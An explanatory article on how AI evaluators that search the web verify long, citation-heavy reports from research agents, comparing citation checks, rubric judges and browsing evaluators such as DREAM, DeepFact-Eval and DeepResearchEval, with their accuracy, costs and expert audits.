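# Verifying long research answers when the evaluator must browse the web too

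## Why does the evaluator have to search the web at all?

A research agent is an AI system that searches and reads the web over many steps, then writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and You.com all offer one, usually under the name "deep research", and people ask them for market analyses, literature reviews or briefings on a changing law. One report can contain hundreds of factual claims and draw on hundreds of pages. People use these agents to avoid reading those pages, so they will not read them afterwards to check the report. If 95 percent of the claims in a 300-claim report are correct, 15 are wrong, and the report does not show which ones.

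Companies and academic groups that test research agents therefore leave more and more of the checking to other AI systems. This is an example of scalable oversight, which refers to methods for supervising AI work that people cannot check well on their own, usually with help from other AI systems.

Most graders use one or more of three methods. The cheapest is an LLM judge, a language model that grades the report from the material it is given and what it learned in training, without searching the web. The judge usually works through a rubric, a list of concrete requirements that a report either meets or does not. For a report on TikTok's legal position in the United States, one requirement might be that it names the law behind the threatened ban. People can write good rubrics, but it takes them a long time. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents an evaluation framework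 from Amazon and Georgia Tech, puts one hand-written set at over 2,800 hours of expert work for 101 questions, or about 28 hours each.

In a citation check, software splits the report into single claims, pairs each claim with the web address the report cites for it, downloads the page and asks a language model whether the page supports the claim. The instructions in *ResearcherBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions from the frontiers of science, are typical: the model must judge from the downloaded text, not from general knowledge, and must answer "unknown" when the page fails to load. A citation check therefore uses the web, but opens only pages that the research agent chose.

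A browsing evaluator is an AI agent that searches the web or opens web pages to grade a report. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), for example, extracts a report's statements and runs web searches on them, even where the report gives no citation. Searching takes more time and money than grading with a rubric or checking citations, so it needs a justification.

### Hard to find, easy to check

Some tests of web-searching agents don't need an evaluator that browses. BrowseComp (Wei et al., OpenAI, 2025) contains 1,266 questions designed to have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. One sample question asks for the title of a conference paper whose first and fourth authors took their undergraduate degrees at two particular universities. Finding that paper could mean going through thousands of author biographies, but confirming a proposed title takes a few minutes. An automatic grader doesn't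 need to search at all, because it only compares the title with a stored answer.

A grader cannot check a research report against a model answer. As Ben Avraham and colleagues point out, two experts who start from the same broad question will write different reports of perhaps equal merit. There is also no program that accepts or rejects a report, such as a briefing on drug shortages, by fixed rules. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that do science, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) find that claims are easiest to audit where such a program exists. For example, a proof assistant like Lean checks every step of a proof automatically. FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes programs to attack mathematical problems, runs each candidate program and scores the result.

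Checking each claim in a long report also takes more work than grading a BrowseComp answer. Suppose a report states that Britain's competition authority closed its investigation of Amazon's marketplace in February 2024. To confirm this, the evaluator has to find the authority's case page, read the timetable and look for later developments, which is roughly the work that the agent did (or should have done). The evaluator then has to do the same for the other 299 claims. Omissions are even harder to check, because a report that leaves out last month's court ruling contains no sentence about it for the evaluator to test.

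### A claim can match its source and still be wrong

When people talk about checking a report's citations, they often confuse citation support (whether the cited page says what the report says it does) with factual correctness (whether the claim is true, regardless of its citation).

Ben Avraham and colleagues give the example of a text that says drivers must change their engine oil every 3,000 miles and cites a web page with exactly that advice. The page supports the claim, but the advice is out of date, because modern cars on synthetic oil can go 7,500 to 10,000 miles between changes. A grader that reads only the cited page will pass the claim, however carefully it reads.

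A true claim can also have a bad citation. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, describes a report that put Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion. Other sources confirm the claim, but the page the report cited for it had never existed. The Amazon claim comes from the same benchmark, and a citation check works there because the authority's own case page, which the agent cited, dates the closure to 3 November.

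Some newer evaluators judge the citation and the fact separately. *CompareDR* (2026) has its model judge the citation from the pages the report cited, and the fact from all the evidence gathered. It also instructs the model to treat a page it could not obtain as missing evidence, not as a contradiction.

Even a perfect citation check would leave a good deal unexamined. *DeepFact* (2026), on scientific reports, points to claims that have no citation, often because the agent combined them from several documents, and to cited sources that are outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level reports, sorts uncited claims by whether a supporting citation is nearby, appears earlier in the report or is missing. A specific figure with no source anywhere in the report still needs verification, but a citation check can't provide it because there is no cited page to open.

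An answer can accurately reflect a source that isn't credible. Vykopal (2026) put 100 claims from five misinformation-prone topics to four chat assistants, and scored the credibility of the sources separately from how well the answers matched them. Perplexity cited the most credible sources. GPT-4o cited non-credible sources more often on sensitive topics.

A research agent can rank first on citation support and last on factual correctness. When Ben Avraham and colleagues graded three open-source agents, LangChain's scored highest on citations, with 15.92 out of 100 against 4.78 for Smolagents and 1.03 for Tongyi, mainly because the other two seldom linked claims to sources. On factual correctness, LangChain's agent scored 44.64, below Smolagents at 58.15 and Tongyi at 55.09. Three agents are too few to establish a general pattern, but a buyer who looked only at citation scores would have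 chosen the agent with the lowest factual correctness.

### How often citations fail

None of this makes citation checks useless. They catch a great many faults, because research agents produce a great many.

*DeepTRACE*, an audit of public AI search engines and research agents by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, reports the widest range of failures. The researchers split each answer into statements and recorded which sources each statement cited and which sources actually supported it. Citation accuracy, the share of citations whose page supports the statement, ranged from 40 to 80 percent across systems. The audit also found that 74.6 percent of the relevant statements from You.com's research agent, and 97.5 percent of those from Perplexity's, had no support in any listed source.

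The last figure is uncertain because a language model made the some 80,000 judgements in the support grid. On a sample of 100, its judgements correlated with those of human annotators at 0.62, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement. They also excluded about 15 percent of the pages from the calculation because the software failed to read them. The systems date from 2025, so the figures are for products more than a year old. Still, only a very inaccurate judge would find three quarters of the statements in a well-sourced report unsupported.

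More recent studies, which use different measures, find lower failure rates. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested only whether cited addresses were real, using more than 220,000 links from language models and research agents. Depending on the system, 5 to 18 percent of links did not open, and 3 to 13 percent had no record in the Wayback Machine, the main public web archive, and had probably never existed. Research agents cited far more pages per question than ordinary models with search, and invented addresses at a higher rate. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, 10 to 20 percent of claims could not be verified from their citations. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found no support for about 15 to 20 percent of claims in any page the chatbot had retrieved, cited or not. Those claims also scored poorly on factual accuracy.

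The figures do not show a trend, because one study counts links and another counts claims or statements. They do suggest that the harder problem is whether a cited page supports the claim. Software can easily detect a broken link. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) separately measured whether a cited page opens, whether it is relevant and whether it supports the claim. Across 14 models, support for the claim was the weakest of the three.

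Better models have not removed that weakness. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested whether six recent systems could tell if a given research question had already been studied. The systems were given the relevant papers, so failed searches could not explain their errors. They described a supplied paper as a near match 38 times, and independent checks rejected 26 of those descriptions. The sample is small, and the uncertainty range on that 68 percent runs from 38 to 100 percent. Still, this kind of error is hard for any citation check to catch, because the paper exists and is on the right subject, but the answer overstates how closely it matches the research question.

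*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) found that in answers to open-ended essay questions, citations fully supported only about 44 percent of sentences on average, partly because no single web page answers such a question.

### The argument for capability parity

Ben Avraham and colleagues first sorted the criteria in existing benchmarks by what each one measures. The benchmarks thoroughly covered writing quality and adherence to the task. They assessed sources almost entirely by checking citations, and they rarely tested directly whether a claim was true or still current.

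Ben Avraham and colleagues attribute this gap to the graders' limited tools. A research agent can retrieve evidence, compare sources that disagree and take account of the date. An LLM judge can do none of this, and a citation check reads only the pages that the report supplies. A judge whose training ended in spring has no information about a ruling from that autumn, however good its rubric. The researchers therefore propose "capability parity", which means that an evaluator should have abilities similar to those of the agent it grades, including finding and weighing evidence for itself. They apply the principle loosely. DREAM assigns each measure to the simplest grader that can handle it, so an ordinary LLM judge still grades the writing.

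The DREAM paper first tested its factuality score on false claims that a source supports. The researchers assembled 15 pairs by hand, each containing a true claim with a sound source and a false claim with a page supporting it. They then built batches of 15 claims and raised the false share, r, from zero to one. A perfect fact-checker would score 1 − r. DREAM's factuality score, which relies on fresh searches and ignores the report's own citations, fell in nearly a straight line. By comparison, the citation score from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 PhD-level research tasks, stayed at about 100 percent even when every claim was false.

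The flat line was guaranteed, because the test paired each false claim with a matching page. Only the falling line is informative, and it rests on so few items that one misjudged claim moves the score by almost seven points. Many of the items are also well-known falsehoods, such as that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landings were staged, or that people use only a tenth of their brains. Pages debunking these are common, and a language model would probably reject most of these claims without searching. The test had no LLM judge to check this. It shows that a grader has to look beyond the cited page, but not that it has to search the web.

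One of the 15 pairs is more like the problems in real reports. The false claim, from a 2019 study, is that about 46 percent of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity. The true one, from the analytics company Chainalysis, is that illicit activity accounts for less than 1 percent of cryptocurrency transaction volume. But the first figure is a share of bitcoin transactions and the second is a share of the volume of all cryptocurrencies, so finding the newer figure alone doesn't show that the older one was wrong.

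The case for searching the web in particular comes from an experiment by Ben Avraham and colleagues. They chose 20 fast-changing topics and had one research agent write three reports on each: one with current information as of December 2025, one with nothing later than January 2025, and one with nothing later than January 2024. DREAM's coverage score is the share of key facts that a report contains, and an agent lists those facts beforehand by searching the web. DeepResearch Bench instead has a language model write the criteria without searching.

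| Average score over 20 topics | Current report | January 2025 cutoff | January 2024 cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM, coverage of key facts | 79.35 | 44.80 | 22.34 |
| DeepResearch Bench, comprehensiveness | 50.02 | 50.04 | 44.81 |
| DeepResearch Bench, insight | 50.54 | 48.78 | 41.68 |

On the TikTok question, for example, the static criteria check whether a report gives the deadline for the sale of TikTok's American business. A report from early 2025 meets that criterion, even though the deadline it gives was wrong by December. DREAM's list includes the deadline of 23 January 2026 and the joint-venture deal that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, signed in mid-December 2025. On the question about the leadership of the Catholic Church, which got a new pope in 2025, DREAM's score dropped from 64 to zero for both outdated reports. The static comprehensiveness score rose as the reports got older,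 from 48.29 to 53.80 to 55.75.

The static scores did move somewhat. Comprehensiveness fell about five points for the oldest reports, partly because the oldest report on one topic, the civil war in Sudan, scored zero on every measure. Without that topic, the average would have been about 47. The two scales also differ. DeepResearch Bench scores a report relative to a reference report, so 50 means parity and differences look small. The test also favoured DREAM, because the news had moved on all the topics, and a report that stops in 2024 is bound to lose points against a list of facts compiled in December 2025. Even so, DREAM's score rose for the slightly outdated report on two of the 20 topics, protein structure prediction and the supply of GLP-1 weight-loss drugs.

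The experiment supports the modest but important point that search can help an evaluator by improving its checklist. The model that marked the reports against DREAM's list did no searching at that stage, because the searching had been done when the list was written. An expert with an up-to-date rubric could presumably have caught the same omissions, but writing the rubric would take 28 hours per question and have to be repeated a few months later. Human raters also found DREAM's checklist items easier to verify when the agent that wrote them had access to search, with the average verifiability score rising from 0.75 to 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1.

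In a smaller test of reasoning, Ben Avraham and colleagues used the same source material to produce two reports for each of ten questions. One was sound, and the other was fluent but contained planted circular arguments, unsupported causal claims and cherry-picked evidence. DREAM's reasoning score, for which an agent looks up outside evidence, was about 40 percent lower for the flawed reports. The DeepResearch Bench score was about 9 percent lower, and in several pairs it was higher for the flawed report.

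### The same abilities, perhaps the same weaknesses

In all of these experiments, an evaluator that searches the web does better than one that does not. They don't show how often the searching evaluator is right about an ordinary report, where the false claims are less well known than the claim that the Earth is flat.

If the evaluator and the agent send similar queries to the same search engine, they will get much the same pages back, and an outdated page that misled the agent can then seem to confirm its claim independently. Ben Avraham and colleagues list "potential retrieval bias" among DREAM's limitations and regard it as a drawback that comes with using current evidence. As a precaution, they leave the claimed value out of DREAM's queries, so the evaluator looks up the current inflation rate instead of searching for a fall to 2 percent. This should make the evaluator less likely to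 find only what the report already contains, but it cannot help when the search engine ranks the same outdated page first for both queries.

Stopping too soon is another possible inheritance. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) notes that evaluations of search agents and AI search engines have turned up premature stopping, meaning that the system ends its search before the evidence is enough to settle the question, along with heavy reliance on the top results. That is evidence about systems that answer questions. Whether evaluators behave the same way is a separate empirical matter, but DREAM's scoring rule would make the fault hard to see. With S supported claims, P partly supported and C contradicted, the factuality score is

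F = (S + 0.5 P) / (S + P + C).

The formula excludes claims for which the evaluator found too little evidence. An evaluator that stops searching early therefore grades the report only on the claims that were easiest to look up, and readers can't tell this from the score alone.

As a safeguard, Ben Avraham and colleagues replaced the evaluator's underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with DeepSeek-V3.2 and then with Kimi-K2.5. The three research agents kept the same order on every measure except writing quality, so the ranking does not depend on one company's model. It could still be wrong, since three models that read the same misleading page may well make the same mistake.

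A checker can catch a writer's errors even if the two have the same abilities. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, the six systems also checked their own claims about the papers, and they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones while keeping 9 of the 12 correct ones. But those systems were given the right papers, while a browsing evaluator has to find its evidence first, with the same kind of search that may have failed the agent.

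## How does a browsing evaluator check a report, step by step?

A browsing evaluator searches, reads the results, and then either gives a verdict or searches again. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines the wider class of agentic judges as systems that run explicit checks and use the results to reach a verdict. Under this definition, at least one check must gather evidence, test a specific point or reconsider a judgement in light of another check, so asking a model for the same overall score five times and taking a vote doesn't count.

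The definition also has a formal version. An ordinary LLM judge is a single function, which takes in the report and whatever material comes with it and returns a verdict. An agentic judge moves through a series of states:

a_t ~ π(· | s_t),  o_t = Ω(a_t),  s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t),  ŷ = g(s_T)

Here s_t is what the judge has at step t (the report plus everything found so far), a_t is its next action, such as a search, and o_t is what the action returns. The judge adds each result to its state and repeats this until step T, when it turns the final state into a verdict, ŷ. The rule for choosing actions, π, can be a fixed script or depend on what the last search found. T can also be fixed or left to the judge.

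### From report to score

The evaluator first splits the report into claims that it can look up separately. If a claim is too large, the evaluator may find evidence for half of it and accept the whole, even though the rest is wrong or unsupported. This error is called a false acceptance. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) repeatedly found claims accepted on partial evidence when it examined misjudged claims. Splitting the report into smaller claims should help, because a false claim is often mostly true. In the dataset of real-world claims in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), 20.3 percent of whole claims were false, but only 8.3 percent of their parts were.

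Splitting a sentence into more parts can increase false rejections, where the evaluator fails a claim that is correct and supported. A sentence normally fails if any of its parts fails. Suppose an evaluator wrongly rejects 5 percent of true parts, and its mistakes are independent. A true sentence split into five parts will then fail about 23 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* found that splitting helped when each part had its own matching evidence and a reliable verdict. When the evidence was coarse or the verdicts on the parts were unreliable, splitting could make no difference or do harm.

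Evaluators also choose which claims to check. *DeepResearchEval* instructs its agent to focus on core claims that can be checked against public sources, especially numbers, dates and people, and to skip other sentences, so the claims it skips do not affect the score.

When a claim is taken out of a report, the evaluator has to restore any context the claim needs to make sense. *DeepFact* gives the example of a statement that Lawson was established in 1975. This is true of the Japanese company Lawson, Inc., but the brand goes back to an American dairy store of 1939. The statement's source dataset marks it as true, but the *DeepFact* evaluator rejected it.

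*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes treating missing context as important only if adding it would change the verdict. Its example is a claim about John Smith's attitude to government regulations. Without the original context, an evaluator may find that he opposes regulations on AI or healthcare and wrongly conclude that the claim is false. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tries to keep the benefits of both splitting claims and preserving context. Its system breaks a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, but scores the evidence it finds against the full claim.

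Next, the evaluator writes search queries and sends them to a search engine, usually Google. Ideally, the queries leave out the claimed value, as DREAM's do. The *DeepFact* evaluator uses Google, while *DeepResearchEval* and *DailyReport* (2026), a test of search agents on everyday questions, reach it through a service called Serper.

Retrieval can fail without an error message. For example, a page may load normally, but the downloaded text may lack the relevant paragraph because that paragraph is in a collapsed section that opens only when a person clicks on it.

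Evaluators also differ in how much of a page they read. The cheapest to run read only snippets, the few lines that a search engine shows under each link. Others have a language model summarise each page, or give the model the full text. A snippet or summary can leave out a qualification that determines whether the page supports the claim. Even an accurate passage can mislead if it supports the claim by itself but not once the reader knows of a missing condition or contrary finding. *The Warrant Gap* labels such evidence "undercutter", but its method does not solve the problem.

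The evaluator then decides whether it has enough evidence. A scripted evaluator stops at the end of its script. A more flexible one asks a language model whether the evidence is sufficient, and searches again if the answer is no and some budget remains. You et al. caution that stopping on such a signal doesn't show that the judge's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that it roughly matches how often the judge is right.

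The evaluator usually gives each statement one of three verdicts. In *DeepResearchEval*, these are Right, Wrong and Unknown. A statement is Wrong if reliable sources contradict it or if it mixes accurate and inaccurate content. It is Unknown if the agent found too little evidence, including when the evidence confirms only part of it.

Finally, software combines the verdicts into a score, which depends heavily on how Unknown verdicts are counted. *DeepResearchEval* divides the number of Right statements by the number of all statements, so an Unknown lowers the score as much as a Wrong. DREAM leaves unsettled claims out. The last column below applies DREAM's rule to the *DeepResearchEval* counts for six research agents from 2025.

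| Average per report | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Right, share of all | Right, share of settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 47.65 | 2.23 | 8.02 | 82.3% | 95.5% |
| DeepSeek | 19.17 | 1.81 | 4.10 | 76.4% | 91.4% |
| OpenAI | 35.04 | 2.72 | 8.22 | 76.2% | 92.8% |
| Grok 4 | 29.15 | 5.44 | 12.57 | 61.8% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.79 | 6.16 | 16.35 | 60.7% | 85.0% |
| Perplexity | 36.16 | 9.08 | 16.10 | 58.9% | 79.9% |

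Under the second rule, Perplexity's score rises by 21 points, OpenAI overtakes DeepSeek, and Claude overtakes Grok. Neither rule is obviously right, because an Unknown can mean that the research agent made something up or that the evaluator searched badly. The first rule lowers the report's score for the evaluator's bad searches, while the score under the second doesn't reflect them at all.

Mistakes also carry forward into later steps. If the evaluator extracts the wrong claim, it may research that claim competently and reach a well-documented verdict on something that isn't in the report. You et al. therefore argue that anyone testing an agentic judge should examine its plans and intermediate findings as well as its verdicts.

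### Four designs, from least to most searching

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) leaves its evaluator the least freedom. Each of its 130 search tasks has its own tree-shaped rubric and a script that works through it. The leaves of the tree are yes-or-no questions. In a task to find five pieces of furniture within a budget, one question is whether the cited page shows the stated price for the wardrobe. An average tree has 50 nodes, and the largest has 603. A language model drafted the scripts and people corrected them. The whole benchmark took at least 1,000 hours of human work.

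Two tools, both built on OpenAI's o4-mini, check the answer. An extractor copies names, prices and web addresses from the answer, with instructions to add nothing and to return an empty value if something is missing. A verifier receives one statement with the text and a screenshot of the cited page, and judges whether the page supports the statement. The verifier must answer no if the page is irrelevant or won't open.

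The script passes the results up the tree. Some nodes are critical, and if a critical node scores below 1, its parent scores 0. Otherwise the parent's score is the average of its non-critical children, or 1 if all its children are critical. In the furniture task, staying within budget is critical and the five items are not. An answer with three correct items scores 0.6 if it stays within budget and 0 if it goes even slightly over.

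This evaluator mostly opens pages that the answer cites, and *Mind2Web 2* states that it assumes those pages are truthful. A claim needs only one supporting page to pass. In one case, the evaluator passed an answer that gave the year 2016 and cited two pages, one with 2016 and the other with 2017.

To compare the verifier with a human, the researchers sampled 15 tasks, took two answers to each, and had a person repeat 720 of the verifier's yes-or-no judgements. The person and the verifier disagreed on 35, so the raw agreement was 95.1 percent. One of the developers then reviewed those 35 with the person and concluded that the person had been wrong in 27. Of the other eight, three were mistakes by the verifier, four came from text hidden in collapsed sections, and one was the conflict over the year. *Mind2Web 2* counts seven real errors in 720, which makes 99.03 percent of the judgements correct.

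That result is impressive, but the task was narrow. The verifier had to check whether a given page contained a given statement, and people had already written out exactly what to look for. It didn't have to find the page or judge whether the page was accurate.

SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024 in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, runs its own searches. As *DeepFact* describes it, SAFE breaks an answer into very small facts, sends Google a series of queries about each one, and judges from the snippets whether the results support the fact. This made it possible to check claims that have no citation, and it costs very little. It suits facts that a source states in a single sentence, such as a birthplace. But the evidence for a claim in a research report is often spread across a long document, and a snippet shows only a few lines of it. *DeepFact* found that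 checkers of this kind often marked a claim unsupported simply because the search found nothing useful.

*DeepResearchEval* gives its evaluator much more freedom. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, splits the report into parts of a few sentences each. For each part, an agent running on the same model picks out the statements worth checking, whether or not they have citations, and must search before judging any of them. It can search Google, open whole pages and look things up on Wikipedia, and it has up to 30 turns, so it can use each result to choose its next action. It receives the original research question and the part it is checking, but not the rest of the report. For every statement, it returns a label, its sources with excerpts, and its reasoning.

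Four experts labelled 80 statements, and the evaluator agreed with them 73 percent of the time when Wrong and Unknown were merged into one category. A human expert with help from GPT-5.2 then rechecked 20 of the disagreements and sided with the evaluator on 14 (70 percent). If the evaluator and the four experts were right wherever they agreed, the evaluator would have been right on about 72 of the 80 statements, or 90 percent.

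The 90 percent figure may be too high. The person who settled the disagreements had help from a model from the same company as the evaluator's model, so the two models may share mistakes. Nobody rechecked the statements on which the experts and the evaluator agreed, or the 685 agreements in *Mind2Web 2*. Both studies therefore count a mistake made by both the human and the evaluator as a correct verdict.

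*DeepResearchEval* prints five of the disagreements in full, and in all five the experts had accepted the statement and the evaluator had not. One statement put the training of the DeepSeek V3 model at "2,788M" hours of chip time, where the original paper has 2.788M. The evaluator marked this as a thousandfold error, and the re-check upheld this. In countries that write decimals with a comma, the two figures are the same. Another statement said that a basic AI system for sorting patients by urgency costs between $50,000 and $200,000. The evaluator answered Unknown because it found no authoritative standard for the price. The re-check found this too strict, since a source gave exactly this range. One of the evaluator's four pieces of evidence was the report passage it was supposed to be checking.

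Some evaluators use both the report's citations and a fresh search. *DailyReport* searches for each claim but also treats the pages that the report cites as key sources, and separately measures whether each claim agrees with its citation. The cited pages help identify what the report is talking about, but they also make the search less independent of the agent's own choice of sources. Ding and colleagues (August 2026) found no benchmark that covers the whole chain from the claim to its citation, to the passage in the source, and to the source's reliability.

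DeepFact-Eval, the evaluator in *DeepFact*, does the most searching and reading per claim. It checks one sentence of a scientific report at a time and goes through these stages:

1. It reads the whole report to work out what the sentence refers to.
2. It plans a varied set of search queries, meant to cover all the relevant literature.
3. It retrieves documents through Google, and a cheaper model summarises each one.
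4. It asks follow-up questions about each document, to recover details that the summary left out.
5. It judges whether the evidence is sufficient. If not, and if budget remains, it returns to stage 2. Otherwise it gives a verdict with reasons.

In the published tests, DeepFact-Eval's budget was two rounds, five queries a round and 40 retained sources. It runs its stages in a fixed order, so it is less flexible in that respect than the agent in *DeepResearchEval*. But it can use its whole budget to check a single sentence, whereas the other agent spreads its 30 turns over every statement in a part of the report.

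A sentence counts as supported only if the sources cover all of it and no equally credible source contradicts any of it. One contradicted detail makes the whole sentence contradictory, and one unsettled detail makes it inconclusive.

### One claim through the loop

Suppose a report on home energy says, "A 2024 trial in 400 Danish homes found that wall insulation cut heating bills by 30 percent." In this invented example, the trial actually found that gas use fell by 30 percent but bills fell by only 18 percent, because part of every gas bill is a fixed charge. A news agency confused the two figures, several sites copied the story, and the research agent took its sentence from one of those sites. In the steps below, italics mark each choice that the research agent also had to make.

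DeepFact-Eval first reads the report and finds that the sentence is in a passage on household costs and that a university in Aarhus ran the trial. The research agent could not do this because the report did not exist yet. The context helps the evaluator look for the right trial, but it also suggests from the start that the 30 percent refers to money.

The evaluator then chooses its *queries*. A search for "Danish insulation trial heating bills 30 percent" will probably lead to the news stories, and a search for "Aarhus wall insulation trial results" to the university. The evaluator's designers chose its *search engine* in advance. If the evaluator and the research agent both use Google, they will find the same popular news stories near the top of the results.

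Say the search returns three news stories, the university's press release and the scientific paper. The cheaper model's short summary of the paper includes the phrase "reduced heating by 30 percent", which fits either reading. The evaluator now has to choose which page to trust. Three of the five pages say that bills fell by 30 percent, and the summaries of the other two don't contradict them.

The evaluator could still catch the error through its follow-up questions. Like the research agent when it read the news story, it chooses which details to look for. It will miss the error if it asks how large the reduction was, because the paper again gives 30 percent. But if it asks what fell by 30 percent, it will find that the paper's figure is for gas use and begin to doubt the news stories.

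Last, the evaluator decides *when to stop*. All five documents contain the 30 percent figure, so it may well judge the evidence sufficient and pass the sentence without using its second round of searching. If it searches again, a query about the trial's effect on costs would probably find the 18 percent figure, and the sentence would fail under the strict verdict rules.

The evaluator has advantages over the research agent. The agent may have skimmed that news story among hundreds of other pages, while the evaluator has a precise statement to test and can run up to ten queries to check it. But the evaluator still faces nearly every choice that could have misled the agent.

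*DeepFact* reports a real false acceptance much like this one. A report stated that some researchers had proposed training special models to score long texts. DeepFact-Eval accepted the claim based on a second-hand source, a paper that described the earlier work in just those terms. A human expert checked the earlier work and found that the researchers had trained no such model and had used existing language models as judges.

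In another case, the evaluator had good evidence and confirmed nearly everything in a sentence about how a research agent had been tested, but it failed to check one word. The sentence listed the question set Natural Questions among tests that require several steps of reasoning, although people generally treat it as a single-step test.

### What a thorough check costs

With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as its main model, DeepFact-Eval takes in about 517,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per claim and produces about 19,000. *DeepFact* puts the cost at $1.16 per claim at December 2025 prices. Input tokens account for nearly nine tenths of that.

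A report with 300 claims would therefore cost about $350 to check. Token prices change, but the evaluator would still have to read about 155 million tokens. Human experts would cost far more, because the project paid its experts an average of about $30 an hour and a difficult claim can take hours.

Checking related claims in groups of ten, with one set of searches per group, cuts the cost to $0.21 per claim, or $63 for the report, but lowers accuracy on the project's own test by about seven points. If that drop carried over to the 300-claim report, checking each claim separately would produce about 21 more correct verdicts for an extra $285, or roughly $13 each. That looks like good value for a hospital or a law firm with one important report.

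Checking becomes expensive when someone is comparing research agents. *DeepResearchEval* tested nine agents on 100 tasks each, and the 900 reports contained about 50,000 statements to check. Checking them all once would cost about $58,000 at $1.16 a statement, or about $10,500 in groups of ten. Developers will want to repeat the test whenever they change an agent. If they use the scores as a training signal, they need verdicts on far more reports, and quickly. You and colleagues note that every extra action adds cost and delay, and that delays add up when each check has to wait for the result of the last one.

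A deeper check raises the cost of verifying every claim but changes the verdict on only a few, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Developers can save money by having the evaluator read snippets or summaries, using a smaller model, limiting the number of rounds, or checking only the main claims. All four designs do at least one of these. Even DeepFact-Eval uses a cheaper model for its summaries and stops after two rounds.

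Some shortcuts are harmless, such as when the scripts in *Mind2Web 2* skip the remaining questions under a node after a critical one has failed, because the score is already zero. Most other shortcuts remove the step most likely to catch a subtle error, such as the follow-up question about what exactly fell by 30 percent. Checking claims in groups adds another risk, because one misleading page in the shared search results can spoil every verdict in the group.

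## How accurate are browsing evaluators, and who checks them?

Measuring an evaluator's accuracy, called meta-evaluation, requires knowing the right verdicts. Researchers usually ask experts for them, but experts are unreliable judges of claims in long research reports.

*DeepFact* describes the experiment that showed this. The researchers recruited PhD students in five fields, including control theory and public health, who had each published as first author in their specialty. Each student wrote six research questions, and three research agents (OpenAI's, Google's and an open-source one) wrote reports on them. The student then chose the three reports they felt most confident about and judged about 40 sentences from each. The sample favored important and doubtful claims. About a quarter of the sentences were hidden tests, which students had to pass to receive full pay.

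These hidden tests are planted-error claims, which have known answers and sit unmarked among the other claims. Of the 143 planted claims, 120 were genuine sentences that the researchers had altered to make them false. In one, they changed the frequency of antibiotic resistance genes from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300. Another sentence described a study of 245 Duolingo learners in which persistence was among the factors linked to better listening scores. The researchers made persistence the primary factor and added that age and motivation mattered little. The other 23 claims were true, with a narrow scope and a citation that the researchers had checked.

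The students reported high confidence in their answers but got 87 of the 143 right (60.8 percent). Answering "unsupported" every time would have scored 84 percent. At most 23 of their 56 errors could have been true claims they rejected, so they accepted between 33 and 56 of the 120 false claims (28 to 47 percent).

The test set had 15 reports, at three per student, so it covers only five people. The mix of claims was also unusual. Most of the hidden claims were false, so a reader who tends to trust reports will do badly on them. The same students would probably score higher on an ordinary report. Still, they missed more than a quarter of the deliberate errors in their own field, so they can't supply a reliable answer key.

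Adding a second expert may not solve the problem. In a pilot, even a small mismatch in expertise, such as someone who trains language models checking a report on document retrieval, made checking slower and less accurate. These second checkers often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without improving accuracy. Attention also faded over long sessions in the pilot.

Rates of agreement with experts, such as the 73 percent for the *DeepResearchEval* evaluator, are hard to interpret because the rate alone is not enough to tell whether the evaluator or the experts made the mistakes.

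### Letting the evaluator dispute the label

The researchers' solution, Audit-then-Score, allows any label to be revised. An AI evaluator, the challenger, first checks all the claims in the benchmark. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it must submit its evidence and reasoning. An auditor, who can be a human expert or another AI agent, compares this with the reasoning behind the existing label and accepts the stronger case. The researchers update the benchmark with the accepted changes, and only then score the challenger against it.

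In the main experiment, the students audited three challengers in turn. They didn't know how good each one was, and the researchers told them that both the agents' verdicts and their own contained mistakes. The labels' accuracy on the planted-error claims rose each time:

| Round | Challenger | Accuracy of the labels on the 143 hidden claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, experts alone | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
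| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

In the first round, SmolAgents, a general-purpose agent that can browse the web, was right about 40 of the 56 claims that the students had got wrong, and the students changed their verdict on 32 of those 40. The agent was wrong about 23 claims that the students had got right. The students kept their verdict on 19 of these and changed it on four. Their revised verdicts were more accurate than either their original ones or the agent's (about 73 percent).

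On the remaining 16 claims, the students and SmolAgents had made the same mistake, so there was nothing to dispute and the wrong label stayed. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would still have coincided on about 15 claims by chance. The audit could fix so much because the students and the agent were wrong together barely more often than chance. An audit between two evaluators that share their mistakes would fix less.

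Part of the improvement may also come from rechecking the claims. The students returned to disputed claims up to three times, and no comparison group rechecked its work without an agent. The number of claims that needed expert attention fell from 621 to 361, then 247, then 182, and the three audit rounds together took only about a third of the experts' time.

*DeepFact* also tested AI agents as auditors. An agent that judged between its own verdicts and another agent's did better on the hidden claims than either agent had alone. It made little difference whether the stronger agent audited the weaker one or the reverse, so the researchers concluded that the available evidence limited performance more than the auditor's skill did. An auditor can choose the better of two arguments, but it will usually miss a decisive paper that both evaluators missed.

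### What an accuracy score leaves out

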